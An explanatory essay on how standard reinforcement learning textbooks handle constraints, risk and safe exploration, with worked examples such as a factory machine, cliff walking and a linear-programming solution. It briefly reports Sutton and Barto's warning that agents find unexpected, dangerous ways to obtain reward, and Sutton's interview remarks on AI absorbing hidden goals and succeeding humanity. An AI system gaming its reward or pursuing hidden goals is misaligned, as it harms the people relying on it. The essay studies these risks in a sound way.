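# How standard reinforcement learning textbooks treat constraints, risk and safety

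## Rewards, constraints, risk and safe exploration

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. After each decision it receives a number called the reward, and the goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Much of the mathematics comes from dynamic programming, an older method for planning in stages. Applications range from board games to chemical plants.

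People who use a reinforcement learning program usually want more than a high total reward. A plant operator wants high output but also wants the pressure to stay below a set limit. A hospital may reject a treatment rule that works well on average if one patient in fifty does terribly. A robot that eventually walks safely may still fall down stairs many times while it learns. Some standard textbooks make limits part of the problem from the start, while others leave safety until the last chapter.

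### The Markov decision process

All of the books start from the same model of repeated choice, the Markov decision process or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions A(s) open to the learner in each state s, and a rule for what happens next. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, write that rule as a single function,

p(s′, r | s, a),

which is the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, given that the learner takes action a in state s. Nothing earlier affects these odds. Sutton and Barto treat this as a demand on the state, which has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. The demand matters for limits. If a truck has a yearly fuel allowance, for instance, the fuel it has already burnt belongs in the state, because without that figure no rule can take account of what remains.

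Sutton and Barto's worked example is an office robot that collects empty cans and runs on a battery with two charge levels, high and low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go home and recharge. Each can earns a reward of +1. Searching on a low charge may drain the battery, in which case somebody has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. The example shows two ways to steer behaviour. The −3 reward penalises draining the battery, and the action set A(high) prevents the robot from recharging on a high charge by omitting that action. Sutton and Barto omit it because recharging then would be foolish, not because it would be dangerous, but a designer could remove a dangerous action in the same way.

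An even smaller problem shows what a limit does. A factory owns one machine and chooses its speed at the start of each period. "Fast" earns 10 a period and breaks down with probability 0.20. "Slow" earns 6 and breaks down with probability 0.05. A breakdown doesn't change the period's earnings, and a crew always repairs the machine by the next period, so the problem has only one state. The owner requires that breakdowns average at most 0.10 a period. Always running fast exceeds that limit, and always running slow leaves some of the allowance unused. Linear programming, through which Puterman introduces constraints, finds the best policy between the two.

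### The standard objective

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Such a policy is stationary, because it depends only on the current state. If it never randomises, it is also deterministic. For example, "always fast" is stationary and deterministic, while "toss a coin each period, heads for fast" is stationary but random.

The return is the sum of the rewards from some time t onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

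G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Here γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. When it is below 1, the sum stays finite even if the process never ends (so long as the rewards themselves are bounded). Chance affects the return, so the usual objective is its expected value, the average over all the ways things could go. The value function v_π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's book, derives from this definition the relation on which most of the field's algorithms rest, the Bellman equation:

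v_π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_{s′, r} p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v_π(s′) ].

In words, the value of a state is the average reward on the next step plus the discounted average value of the next state. The machine has only one state, so with γ = 0.9, the value of always running fast satisfies v = 10 + 0.9v, which gives v = 100. The value of always running slow is 60.

The same equation can count breakdowns if they take the place of the reward. Running fast for ever yields b = 0.20 + 0.9b, or 2 discounted breakdowns, and running slow yields 0.5. A steady rate of 0.10 a period would come to exactly 1. So measuring how far a given policy breaks a limit calls for no new theory at all. The difficulty comes in choosing a policy, because the usual method compares actions on a single number. That method replaces the average over actions with a maximum:

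v\*(s) = max_a Σ_{s′, r} p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v\*(s′) ].

In a finite, discounted MDP, a policy that always picks an action with the highest optimal action value is optimal from every starting state. It needs no memory or randomisation.

Bertsekas works with costs rather than rewards. In *Corrections for Dynamic Programming and Optimal Control*, he writes x for the state and u for the control (his word for an action), and the planner minimises an expected cost over the controls in a set U(x). Minimising a cost is equivalent to maximising a reward equal to its negative, and U(x) corresponds to A(s).

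Sutton and Barto adopt this objective and also propose, as the reward hypothesis, that it captures all of what people mean by goals. A student who accepts the hypothesis will try to express every wish about behaviour through the reward, as with the −3 for the flat battery. An author can add at least four other things to the basic model.

### A limit on an expected total

The mildest addition keeps the reward as it is and puts a limit on the expected total of something else. The result is a constrained MDP. Csaba Szepesvári, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, gives the definition in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. There are several reward functions, r₀, r₁, …, r_n, and V_π(r_i, μ) stands for the expected discounted total of r_i when the starting state comes from a distribution μ. The task is to

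maximise V_π(r₀, μ) subject to V_π(r_i, μ) ≥ θ_i for i = 1, …, n.

For the machine, r₀ is the earnings and r₁ is −1 for each breakdown. Because r₁ is negative, the owner's upper limit on breakdowns becomes a lower limit, θ₁, on the expected discounted sum of r₁. With γ = 0.9, an allowance of 0.10 breakdowns a period gives θ₁ = −0.10/(1 − 0.9) = −1.

With a penalty, the designer chooses how much reward to subtract for each breakdown and accepts however many breakdowns follow. A limit of this sort instead sets the number of breakdowns allowed, and the designer accepts whatever earnings are lost by staying within it. The textbooks disagree about whether a well-chosen penalty can always replace a limit.

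The limit applies to an average over runs, so a policy can satisfy it even if some runs exceed it. Szepesvári's definition allows policies that randomise and remember the past. Suppose the factory tosses two coins on the first morning, runs the machine fast for ever if both land heads, and otherwise runs it slow for ever. The expected breakdown rate is ¼ × 0.20 + ¾ × 0.05 = 0.0875, which is within the limit. But in a quarter of runs on average, the machine breaks down at twice the permitted rate for ever.

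### A hard constraint

A hard constraint must hold on every run. When it concerns actions, the designer can enforce it by removing the forbidden ones from the action set A(s), without changing the rest of the theory. Szepesvári's notation includes a set Z of permitted state-action pairs, so his constrained MDP can express this kind of rule as well as limits on totals.

Forbidden states take more work because, to keep a system out of one for certain, the designer has to remove every action that has any chance of leading there. If this leaves another state with no permitted actions, that state becomes forbidden too, and the designer repeats the removal until nothing changes. If the starting state is still allowed, a safe policy exists, and ordinary dynamic programming can find the best one using the remaining actions.

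Often no policy can guarantee that the constraint will hold from the starting state. The machine can break down at either speed, so no policy can guarantee that it never will. Nor can any policy guarantee a weaker limit of at most one breakdown in any ten periods, because even at the slow speed, about 9% of ten-period stretches have two or more. This is a good practical reason to limit averages or probabilities instead, and it applies to most systems with any noise.

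### Risk

Expected return also ignores how outcomes spread around their mean. A sure payment of 10 and an even chance of 0 or 20 both have mean 10, so a learner that maximises expected return has no reason to prefer either, though plenty of people would take the sure 10. A learner with a risk-sensitive objective would prefer one to the other, because that objective also depends on the spread.

One such objective is the certainty equivalent under exponential utility,

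−(1/t) log E[exp(−tR)],

where R is the outcome and t > 0 sets the strength of the aversion to risk. The formula gives the sure payment that would be exactly as good as the gamble. Take t = 0.1. An outcome of 0 contributes exp(0) = 1 and an outcome of 20 contributes exp(−2), about 0.135, so their average is about 0.568. The logarithm of that is −0.566, and multiplying by −10 gives 5.66. The sure payment keeps its value of 10. The bad outcome dominates the average because the exponential shrinks the good one to almost nothing, and the choice of t decides how strongly it does so. At t = 0.01 the gamble is worth about 9.50, and as t grows the figure falls towards 0, the worst case.

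Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within the worst given fraction of cases. The gamble has a CVaR of 0 over the worst half of cases, because those outcomes are all zero. Its CVaR is about 6.67 over the worst three-quarters and equals the mean over all cases. The sure 10 has a CVaR of 10 for every fraction.

Neither measure is an expected sum of rewards, so the Bellman equation above does not compute it. That equation passes means from one state to the next, and a mean does not show how spread out the returns are. Risk also overlaps with constraints more than a division into chapters might suggest, since a designer can maximize expected return while requiring a CVaR of at least 5, say. The gamble would fail that requirement if CVaR were averaged over the worst half of outcomes, but meet it over the worst three-quarters.

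### Safe exploration

So far the probabilities have been known, but a learner usually has to discover them by acting. Safe exploration means gathering the experience needed to learn while keeping harm acceptably rare during learning.

Suppose the factory doesn't know how often its machine breaks down at either speed, and runs it fast for fifty periods to find out. If the true rate is 0.20, it should expect about ten breakdowns, and its estimate will still have a standard error of nearly 0.06. A constrained MDP as defined above doesn't limit those breakdowns, because the constraint applies to the policy the factory finally adopts. A learner could therefore damage a lot of equipment before it finds a policy that meets every constraint.

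Safe exploration is in tension with how the field usually thinks about exploration. *Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (Szepesvári, 2010) presents methods based on "optimism in the face of uncertainty", in which the learner treats a little-known action as about as good as the evidence allows. This is an efficient way to collect reward while learning, because the learner either gets a high reward from the action or soon finds that it rated the action too highly. But it also steers the learner towards the actions it knows least about. If the reward leaves out a harm, such as a machine breaking down, the optimism takes no account of it.

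Experience alone cannot fix this, because the agent has no experience of an unknown action when it first tries it. The agent also needs a simulator, records from earlier operation, or an assurance that the slow speed is safe enough to fall back on.

### The books and their core chapters

Most students learn about these ideas, if at all, from a small number of books. Sutton and Barto published the first edition of their textbook in 1998 and a second, about twice as long, in 2018. The standard reference in operations research is Puterman's *Markov Decision Processes* (1994). Its successor, Puterman and Chan's *Markov Decision Processes and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is 780 pages long, and Cambridge University Press's *Optimization, OR and risk* catalogue listed it for September 2026.

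Bertsekas wrote more than twenty books before his death in June 2026, and MIT adopted many of them for its courses, according to MIT News' *Professor Emeritus Dimitri Bertsekas, influential computer scientist and prolific author, dies*. The books relevant here are the two volumes of *Dynamic Programming and Optimal Control* and his reinforcement learning books. The two volumes first appeared in 1995, according to his *Pub list* (2020), and have since gone through several editions. The reinforcement learning books came out between 2019 and 2025, and his web page *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control* describes them all. Szepesvári's 2010 book is by far the shortest of the set, and he explains on its web page, *Algorithms of Reinforcement Learning*, that he wanted it short.

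A topic's position in a textbook matters because few courses reach the end. The core chapters are the ones a book's authors recommend for a first course or for newcomers.

| Authors | Editions | Core chapters |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton and Barto | 1998, 2018 | Chapters 1–10 of 17 (2018 edition) |
| Puterman; Puterman and Chan | 1994; 2026 | Chapters 2–5 of 11 (2026 book) |
| Bertsekas | Dynamic programming from 1995; reinforcement learning 2019, 2020, 2022, 2025 | Chapter 1 of 3 (2025 textbook) |
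| Szepesvári | 2010 | Chapter 1 of 4 |

Some textbooks give firmer advice than others about what to teach. Sutton and Barto want their ten chapters taught in order in a one-semester course. Puterman and Chan name the chapters for a course on MDPs, which cover the model, its applications, finite-horizon problems, and discounted infinite-horizon problems. Chapters 2 to 6 of Puterman's 1994 book cover the same subjects. Bertsekas calls his first chapter a foundational platform and leaves the choice of further topics to the instructor, so a course based on his book may go well beyond its core. Szepesvári offers no course plan, but he tells readers new to MDPs to spend enough time on the opening chapter before moving on.

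An author may leave a topic out of the core without thinking it unimportant. Szepesvári gives results only for the expected total discounted reward, and in his preface he calls this a compromise to keep the book short. He chose that criterion because it is widely used and the easiest to handle mathematically.

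## Sutton and Barto put safety in the last chapter

In the index of Sutton and Barto's 2018 edition, the entry for safety lists one page about computer memory and three at the end of the final chapter. The index has no entries for constraints or risk. There is a good case for this arrangement, although it could look like neglect.

A single reward keeps the theory simple. Because some policy in a finite MDP is optimal from every starting state, Sutton and Barto can define an optimal policy in a sentence and spend the rest of the book on ways to find one or come close. Their methods also work whatever the reward measures, so the same update rule applies to a board game and a chemical plant. A limit on a total complicates the theory, because the best action in one state then depends on how much of the allowance the policy uses in the others.

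Much of safety was also an unsolved problem when Sutton and Barto wrote. Their final chapter, "Frontiers", covers topics that matter to the future of the field, many of which go beyond what anyone reliably knows. They describe the safe use of learning agents in the physical world as one of the most pressing, so its place in the last chapter doesn't mean they think it unimportant. Control engineers have long built automatic controllers for aircraft and chemical plants, where a mistake can be catastrophic, and Sutton and Barto want reinforcement learning researchers to adapt those methods.

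This is convincing about harm during learning but less convincing about limits on expected totals. Operations researchers had solved that problem for MDPs with known probabilities long before 2018, and Puterman's 1994 book, which Sutton and Barto cite for MDP theory, covers it.

### The reward hypothesis

The case for a single reward rests on the reward hypothesis in section 3.2. Sutton and Barto write that everything people mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected cumulative sum of one scalar signal. They credit the suggestion to the computer scientist Michael Littman.

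Under the reward hypothesis, a single number has to represent both output and safety, and the spread of outcomes doesn't count. Because rewards are summed, a large later gain can offset earlier harm.

Sutton and Barto are fairly tentative about the reward hypothesis. A few pages earlier they grant that the MDP framework may not usefully represent every decision-learning problem, and an exercise asks students whether they can think of clear exceptions. They defend the hypothesis by pointing to its record in practice and leave formal tests to others. For example, researchers have taught a robot to walk by rewarding forward motion, and taught robots to escape from mazes by giving a reward of −1 for every step spent inside.

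When these early examples include harm, they subtract it from the reward. The can-collecting robot might receive a negative reward when it bumps into something or when somebody yells at it. A robot arm that picks up and places objects gets +1 for each success and loses a little for every jerky movement. In another example, a learner sets the temperature and stirring rate of a bioreactor, a vat in which bacteria make a useful chemical, and the reward is the rate of production. An operator worried about overheating would have to subtract a penalty from that reward or remove the hottest settings from the action set.

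Sutton and Barto also give advice on reward design that is relevant to limits. They say the reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them and still lose the game. They recommend putting knowledge about good methods in the program's starting policy or value estimates.

It isn't obvious whether a limit is part of what the robot's owner wants or an instruction about how to achieve it. "Collect the cans without hitting anyone" can be read either way. But a chess player wants to control the centre of the board only because it helps to win, whereas the robot's owner wants nobody hurt whether or not that helps with the cans. On that reading, the limit is part of what the owner wants and belongs in the reward, which is consistent with the example of the robot and the yelling.

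Section 3.2 gives no method for choosing the size of a penalty, such as how many collected cans should offset one collision. The −3 for a flat battery in the recycling example is given without a reason. Sutton and Barto return to the question fourteen chapters later and report that designers usually settle it by trial and error.

### Cliff walking

The core chapters contain one well-known example about danger. In Example 6.6, a learner walks across a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The start and the goal are at the two ends of the bottom row, and the squares between them are a cliff. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, with no discounting. Stepping onto a cliff square gives −100 and sends the learner back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, while the route along the far side of the grid takes 17.

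The learner explores by an ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1. It takes the action it currently rates best on 90% of steps and picks one of the four directions at random on the other 10%. When the action it rates best is to go right, it therefore has a 0.1 × ¼ = 0.025 chance of stepping down instead. Ten squares on the edge route have the cliff directly below them. The chance of getting past all ten is 0.975¹⁰, or about 0.78, so roughly 22% of walks along the edge end in a fall.

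The learner has to start again after each fall, so it falls an average of 0.22/0.78, or about 0.29, times per completed trip. It loses about 29 points to those falls, while the edge route saves only four. On the far side, a random step usually wastes only a move or two.

Sutton and Barto run two algorithms on this grid. Both keep an estimate Q(S, A) of how much reward will follow from taking action A in state S, and both adjust it after every step. Sarsa uses the rule

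Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γQ(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)],

where α is the size of the adjustment, R is the reward, S′ is the next state and A′ is the action that the learner actually takes there. On one visit in forty to an edge square, A′ is the step over the cliff. Its value is below −100, and that drags down the estimate for the move that led to the square. The loss works its way back along the edge, one square at a time, until the detour looks better.

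Q-learning replaces Q(S′, A′) with max_a Q(S′, a), the value of the best action in the next state, regardless of which action the learner takes there. Stepping off the cliff is never the best action, so the −100 never reaches the estimates for the neighbouring squares. Q-learning therefore finds the optimal policy and learns values that are correct for a walker who never slips. It still collects less reward per episode than Sarsa, because the walker using those values slips one step in forty.

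A variant called Expected Sarsa averages over the possible next actions, weighting each by its probability. Its updates therefore include the 2.5% chance of a slip even when no slip occurs. In the comparison that Sutton and Barto reproduce, it kept Sarsa's advantage over Q-learning and also outperformed Sarsa.

Sarsa takes the route Sutton and Barto call "safer" because that route has the higher average return, not because the algorithm is averse to risk. Given the way the learner explores, the edge route averages about −42 and the far route about −17. With little enough exploration, the edge route becomes the better one, even though the penalty for a fall is unchanged. Once ε drops to about 0.015, falls lower the average return by less than four points a trip, and the edge route beats the far one. Sutton and Barto point out that if ε shrinks gradually to zero, both algorithms settle on the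 edge route.

The two algorithms differ only in how they treat noise from the learner's own exploration. If gusts of wind sometimes pushed the walker towards the cliff, the gusts would be part of the environment's transition probabilities, so Q-learning would take them into account and might keep its distance as well.

So cliff walking teaches a narrow lesson about safety, that the best policy to follow after learning can be a bad one to follow while still exploring. It doesn't show how to learn without falling, since both algorithms learn about the cliff by walking off it.

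### Risk and limits in the case studies

Chapter 16 describes applications, and in several of them the designers had to deal with risk or limits that the theory chapters leave out. The clearest example is Watson, the IBM system that beat human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. A contestant who picks a Daily Double square must bet some or all of their score before seeing the clue.

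Gerald Tesauro and colleagues at IBM trained a neural network on millions of simulated games to estimate v̂, Watson's chance of winning from any position. They then valued each bet by

q̂(s, bet) = p × v̂(score + bet, …) + (1 − p) × v̂(score − bet, …),

where p is Watson's estimated chance of answering correctly in that category. This is the standard approach, and the obvious next step is to make the bet with the highest value. Tesauro's team found that doing so involved "a frightening amount of risk". They made two changes. They subtracted a small fraction of the standard deviation between the two outcomes, and they banned any bet that would push Watson's chance of winning below a set level if the answer was wrong.

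In an invented example, Watson is 75% likely to answer correctly. A large bet gives it a 90% chance of winning the game if it is right and 30% if it is wrong, for an average of 75%. With a small bet, those chances are 78% and 62%, for an average of 74%. Maximising the average chance of winning therefore favours the large bet. The standard deviations are about 26 percentage points for the large bet and 7 for the small one. Subtracting a tenth of the standard deviation from each average gives 72.4% for the large bet and 73.3% for the small one, so Watson now bets small. A rule against bets that could leave its chance of winning below 40% would exclude the large bet whatever its average.

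The case is odd because v̂ is already a chance of winning. The margin of victory doesn't matter, so if the estimates are right, the bets with the highest average v̂ win the most games and any adjustment loses some. Sutton and Barto report that the changes slightly lowered Watson's expectation of winning but greatly reduced downside risk. They don't say why that was worth it. One plausible reason is that the estimates could be wrong, and a bet of the whole score relies on them most heavily.

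A study of gliding shows the limits of penalties. Gautam Reddy and colleagues used Sarsa to teach a simulated glider to gain height in rising air. They first rewarded the altitude gained by the end of a flight and gave a large penalty for touching the ground, but the glider failed to learn in flights of realistic length. A reward every second for the speed and acceleration of the rising air around the glider worked best. As Sutton and Barto describe it, this reward has no term for the ground, yet the glider touched the ground less and less often, until it almost never did. The reward also has more to do with how to gain height than with the height itself, which goes against the advice of section 3.2.

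One of the pages listed in the index entry for safety describes a learning controller that Engin İpek and colleagues designed for a computer's main memory. The controller decides when to open and close rows of memory cells and when to read or write, and earns a reward of 1 for each read or write. The hardware has many timing rules, and breaking them could damage the integrity of the system, so İpek's team removed any command that would break a rule from the action set for that moment. The controller also has a "do nothing" command for moments when no other command is legal.

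In the recycling example, leaving out an action saved the robot from a pointless trip. Here, leaving out actions imposes a hard constraint, both during learning and afterwards. The controller picked a random command 5% of the time, but only from the legal ones. Sutton and Barto observe that its exploration "could not endanger the integrity of the physical system". Performance suffered little. In simulations of nine demanding programs, the controller outperformed the best conventional one by 7% to 33%, with an average of 19%, and continuing to learn while the programs ran improved performance by 8% over a fixed policy.

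The method works because the engineers knew the rules beforehand. They left the controller to learn how the processors would behave and which order of commands would be fastest. In a hospital or on a road, nobody can write down every dangerous action in every state. An action set also can't express a limit that applies only on average, such as the factory's 0.10 breakdowns a period, unless the state keeps a running count.

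In the study of web services, Georgios Theocharous and colleagues at Adobe wanted to choose which offers a bank's website should show to returning customers. A new policy might do worse than the old one, so they needed to evaluate it before deploying it, using data collected under a different policy. One data set held about 200,000 interactions in which the bank had picked one of seven offers at random.

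The usual tool is importance sampling, which Sutton and Barto teach in the core chapters. It weights each recorded outcome by how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to take the same actions. If the new policy makes a particular offer 90% of the time and the old, random policy made it one time in seven, one visit with that offer has a weight of 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. A customer who saw the favoured offer on three visits in a row has a weight of about 250. Only one customer in 343 would have seen it three times in a row, so a handful of people can dominate the estimate.

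Theocharous's team used a method that accounts for this noise and guarantees, with high probability, that the new policy improves on the current one. Adobe made the algorithm a standard part of its marketing software because of such guarantees. Sutton and Barto call the method a central component of the research but omit its details to focus on the learning algorithms. That is a pity, because the method is the closest thing in the book to a test that a policy should pass before anyone uses it.

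### Sections 17.4 to 17.6

The last chapter returns to the choice of a reward, which section 3.2 left open. Sutton and Barto warn in section 17.4 that agents can find unexpected ways to obtain reward, some of them undesirable or even dangerous. They see this as an old problem with every method based on optimisation. In practice, they write, a designer tries a reward, watches what the agent learns, changes the reward and tries again. A household robot's failed attempts would happen in someone's home, where they can do more harm than in a simulator.

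Sutton and Barto also describe ways to design better rewards. One is to infer a reward from an expert's behaviour, though many different rewards would explain the same behaviour. Another is to automate the trial and error with an outer program that proposes rewards, lets an agent learn from each, and scores the result against the designer's actual goal.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Barto found in experiments that the best reward for an agent isn't always the designer's own goal, because the agent has limited time, computing power and information. Similarly, animals can't measure the nutritional value of food, so evolution gave them a liking for certain tastes. Since a good reward may not match what the designer wants, nobody can check the intended limits on behaviour just by reading it.

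Section 17.5 lists six issues for future research. The first five are about making agents more capable: learning continuously with neural networks, finding good representations, planning with learned models, choosing their own tasks, and curiosity. The sixth is the problem of making it "acceptably safe" to put learning agents into physical environments.

Curiosity and safety are both on that list, but Sutton and Barto don't discuss how the two aims might conflict. They suggest encouraging curiosity by rewarding an agent for encountering something new or for being able to change its surroundings. Like optimism in the face of uncertainty, such a reward draws the agent towards the actions it knows least about.

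The longest discussion of safety is in section 17.6, "The Future of Artificial Intelligence". It begins with the promise of the field, then introduces the dangers through a 2000 talk by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Simon invoked Prometheus, who stole fire for humanity, and Pandora, who released evils on the world. He urged his audience to see themselves as designers of the future.

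Sutton and Barto recommend simulators, where an agent can make mistakes without damaging anything. Their own case studies fit this advice well, since none has a learner exploring where it could physically hurt someone. But they also argue that a simulation is often too crude to produce a policy that works safely in reality, especially where people's behaviour matters, as in education, healthcare and transport. They want agents to learn in the real world, and they write that the warnings are worth heeding because of these agents.

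They then separate two problems. One is that the agent may learn the wrong thing. A designer who specifies a goal only through a reward won't know how closely the agent will meet it until learning is over. They illustrate the problem with Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom floods the house, and with a story that the mathematician Norbert Wiener used in 1964, in which a magic paw grants wishes literally. They consider careful reward design essential when people can't check the agent's actions or easily interrupt it.

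One sentence in this passage covers most of what later books treat as constrained and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning. It lists ways engineers have reduced the risks of optimisation: hard constraints, soft constraints (which a system may break for a penalty), robust policies (which still work when the model is somewhat wrong), risk-sensitive policies and multiple objectives. Sutton and Barto add that researchers have adapted some of these to reinforcement learning and that more work is needed. They don't define these terms or cite sources for them.

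The notes at the end of the chapter don't help either. They give references section by section but stop at 17.5, and the entry for that section lists many papers on curiosity but none on safety. Section 17.6 itself refers to Simon, Goethe, Wiener and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describe the danger but don't supply an algorithm. A student who wanted to know how to impose a hard constraint would have to look in another book or work from the example of İpek's memory controller, which has one.

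The other problem is safe exploration. Sutton and Barto ask how to keep a learning agent from harming its environment, other agents or itself, then immediately revise this to the more realistic aim of keeping the probability of harm acceptably low. A limit on the probability of harm is a constraint, though they don't write it as one.

Sutton and Barto look to control engineering for ways to manage the risks of reinforcement learning. Control engineers model a system carefully, check the model and test the controller at length. They also have theory about when an adaptive controller will remain stable even if they don't fully know the system. Sutton and Barto admit that the theory's guarantees depend on its assumptions being valid. Still, they think the risks of reinforcement learning are not completely different from ones engineers have already managed, and that developers have an obligation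 to follow and extend the best practices of those fields.

Borrowing guarantees from control engineering is a sensible plan, but it fits poorly with the rest of the book. Sutton and Barto say in their preface that they chose topics based on their interest in model-free methods that need little computation. Model-free methods learn without a model of the environment. Control engineers derive their guarantees largely from models, so an agent that borrowed those guarantees would need some of the knowledge that model-free methods do without.

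One possible compromise is to run a model-free algorithm inside limits that come from engineering knowledge, as İpek's team did with Sarsa in the memory controller. The limits needed to cover only what the controller must never do, which is much less than a full model. This is easy for a system with published timing rules, but for a robot among people, someone would first have to work out the rules, and the theory of adaptive control might help with that. Sutton and Barto describe the memory controller in chapter 16 but don't use it in section 17.6.

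### Before and after 2018

Most of this material is new to the second edition. When the first appeared in 1998, Watson, the memory controller and Adobe's offers were all at least ten years away. The 2018 preface describes the discussion of society as an addition to the final chapter. Sutton and Barto explain that artificial intelligence was still mostly a promise in the mid-1990s, but was changing millions of lives by the second edition. Wiener had given the basic warning more than thirty years before the first edition, so it didn't depend on that progress.

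Sutton discussed rewards and values again after winning the 2024 Turing Award. In *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what reward a general learning agent should have. Sutton answered that the reward function is arbitrary. In chess it is winning, and for a squirrel it might be nuts. He argued that reinforcement learning has a definition of the right thing to do, which is "the thing that gets you reward". He was contrasting it with language models, which in his view have no real goal, so his claim is about what makes an action correct within the theory. Under that definition, much depends on whoever picks the reward.

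Patel also proposed giving AI systems good values, as parents do with children, so that the systems would be honest and refuse harmful requests. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone could agree on. He accepted that people try to teach their children general principles, and added that change should be voluntary. He thinks AI or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed present-day humanity, because nobody governs the whole world, researchers will eventually understand intelligence and go beyond the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

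In the book, Sutton and Barto stressed Simon's point that people can design their future. In the interview, Sutton dwelt more on how little control anyone has over it, though he agreed that people should try to make it good. Barto was not interviewed, so the change of emphasis is Sutton's alone. The interview did not cover constraints or harm during learning. Sutton himself raised the danger that an AI might send out copies of itself to learn about the world, then take in viruses or hidden goals when it absorbed what they had learned.

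## Puterman treats constraints as an extension of linear programming

A planner who knows the transition probabilities can cap a long-run average, such as the factory's 0.10 breakdowns a period, by adding one constraint to a problem that any linear programming package can solve. Puterman covers this in section 8.9 of his 1994 book, "State Action Frequencies, Constrained Models and Models with Variance Criteria". The section takes up fourteen of the book's more than 600 pages, and about four of those fourteen cover constraints.

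Puterman's treatment of constraints is short, and that is the best argument for where he put it. By section 8.9, he has already formulated discounted, total-reward and average-reward problems as linear programs, so adding a constraint requires hardly any new theory.

The method was also well established by then. Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre, in *The Linear Programming Approach*, date its use for MDPs to the early 1960s. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces the study of constraints to a 1970 book by the operations researcher Cyrus Derman. That book has a chapter titled "State-action frequencies and problems with constraints". Puterman also covers state-action frequencies and constraints together, but in a section rather than a chapter.

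### An MDP as a linear program

Linear programming maximises a weighted sum of variables while keeping other weighted sums of them within limits. To put an MDP in this form, the planner describes a policy by its state-action frequencies, as Puterman calls them. The frequency x(s, a) is the long-run fraction of periods in which the process is in state s and the policy takes action a. If r(s, a) is the expected reward for that state and action, the average reward per period is the sum of r(s, a)x(s, a) over all state-action pairs, which is a weighted sum of the frequencies.

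The frequencies must be nonnegative, and they must add up to 1 because the process is always in some state and the policy always takes some action. Over a long run, the process also enters each state as often as it leaves, give or take one, if a period when it stays in the same state counts as both. So the fraction of periods spent in state j must equal the fraction that end with a move into j.

The whole program is:

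maximise Σ_{s,a} r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to

Σ_a x(j, a) = Σ_{s,a} p(j | s, a) x(s, a) for every state j (balance),

Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) = 1 (normalisation),

Σ_{s,a} c_k(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ b_k for k = 1, …, K (constraints),

x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

Here c_k(s, a) is the expected amount of some unwanted thing, such as breakdowns, and b_k is the most the planner will accept on average. Without the constraint rows, this is the ordinary average-reward problem. Kallenberg's example is a stock manager who wants low total costs and shortages below a given level.

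A solution is a table of frequencies, and turning it into a policy takes one division:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_{a′} x(s, a′).

If the process spends 30% of all periods in some state, and the policy takes a certain action there in 10% of all periods, the policy should choose that action a third of the time when in that state. In states with a frequency of zero, it can choose any action. Kallenberg reports that Derman proved that if any policy meets the limits, some stationary policy is optimal, so a policy gains nothing by using the past. The proof covers unichain MDPs, in which the process eventually settles into a single group of states under any stationary deterministic policy, wherever it starts.

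The linear program has a practical advantage over penalties. If no policy can meet the limits, the program has no solution, and the planner finds that out at once. A designer who uses a penalty gets no such warning.

### How much randomising a constraint needs

The program also bounds how complicated an optimal policy needs to be. At least one optimal solution is basic, meaning it is a corner of the set of allowed frequencies. A corner has at most as many positive variables as the program has independent rows, so counting those rows gives the bound.

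An MDP with n states has n balance rows. One is redundant, because if the process enters and leaves every other state equally often, it must do the same in the last one. The other n − 1 balance rows and the normalisation row make n rows, so a basic solution has at most n positive frequencies. If the process visits every state, each state has at least one positive frequency. Each must then have exactly one, so the policy takes a single action in each state. This is another proof that an unconstrained problem has a deterministic optimal policy.

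Each constraint adds a row, which allows one more positive frequency. With K constraints, at most n + K frequencies can be positive, so the policy needs to randomise in at most K states. States that the policy never visits don't change this limit, because their balance rows contain only zeros once the unused actions are removed. A constraint with some allowance left over doesn't cause any randomising either, because the unused allowance counts as a positive variable and takes up the extra place.

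Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, proves this bound for average rewards in unichain MDPs. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a similar result for discounted rewards, even when the number of states is infinite. It shows that M constraints require at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises. A controller with a million states and two constraints therefore needs to randomise in at most two states.

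### The machine solved

The factory's machine has one state and two speeds, so its program has two variables. The balance row drops out, because a crew always has the machine ready for the next period. What remains is:

maximise 10x(fast) + 6x(slow)

subject to x(fast) + x(slow) = 1 and 0.20x(fast) + 0.05x(slow) ≤ 0.10.

Replacing x(slow) with 1 − x(fast) turns the limit into 0.05 + 0.15x(fast) ≤ 0.10, so the machine can run fast in at most a third of periods. Earnings per period are 6 + 4x(fast), so the factory should run it fast in exactly a third of periods and earn 7.33 a period. Of the two deterministic policies, always running fast breaks the limit and always running slow earns only 6.

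Raising the allowance from 0.10 to 0.11 would let the machine run fast in another 6.7% of periods and earn another 0.267, so the limit costs the owner about 26.67 for each breakdown it prevents. This figure, the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, would help the owner decide whether the limit is worth keeping. But if the factory replaced the limit with a penalty of that size for each breakdown, the two speeds would be equally good and the factory would have no reason to choose the one-third mix. Szepesvári also discusses this weakness of fixed penalties.

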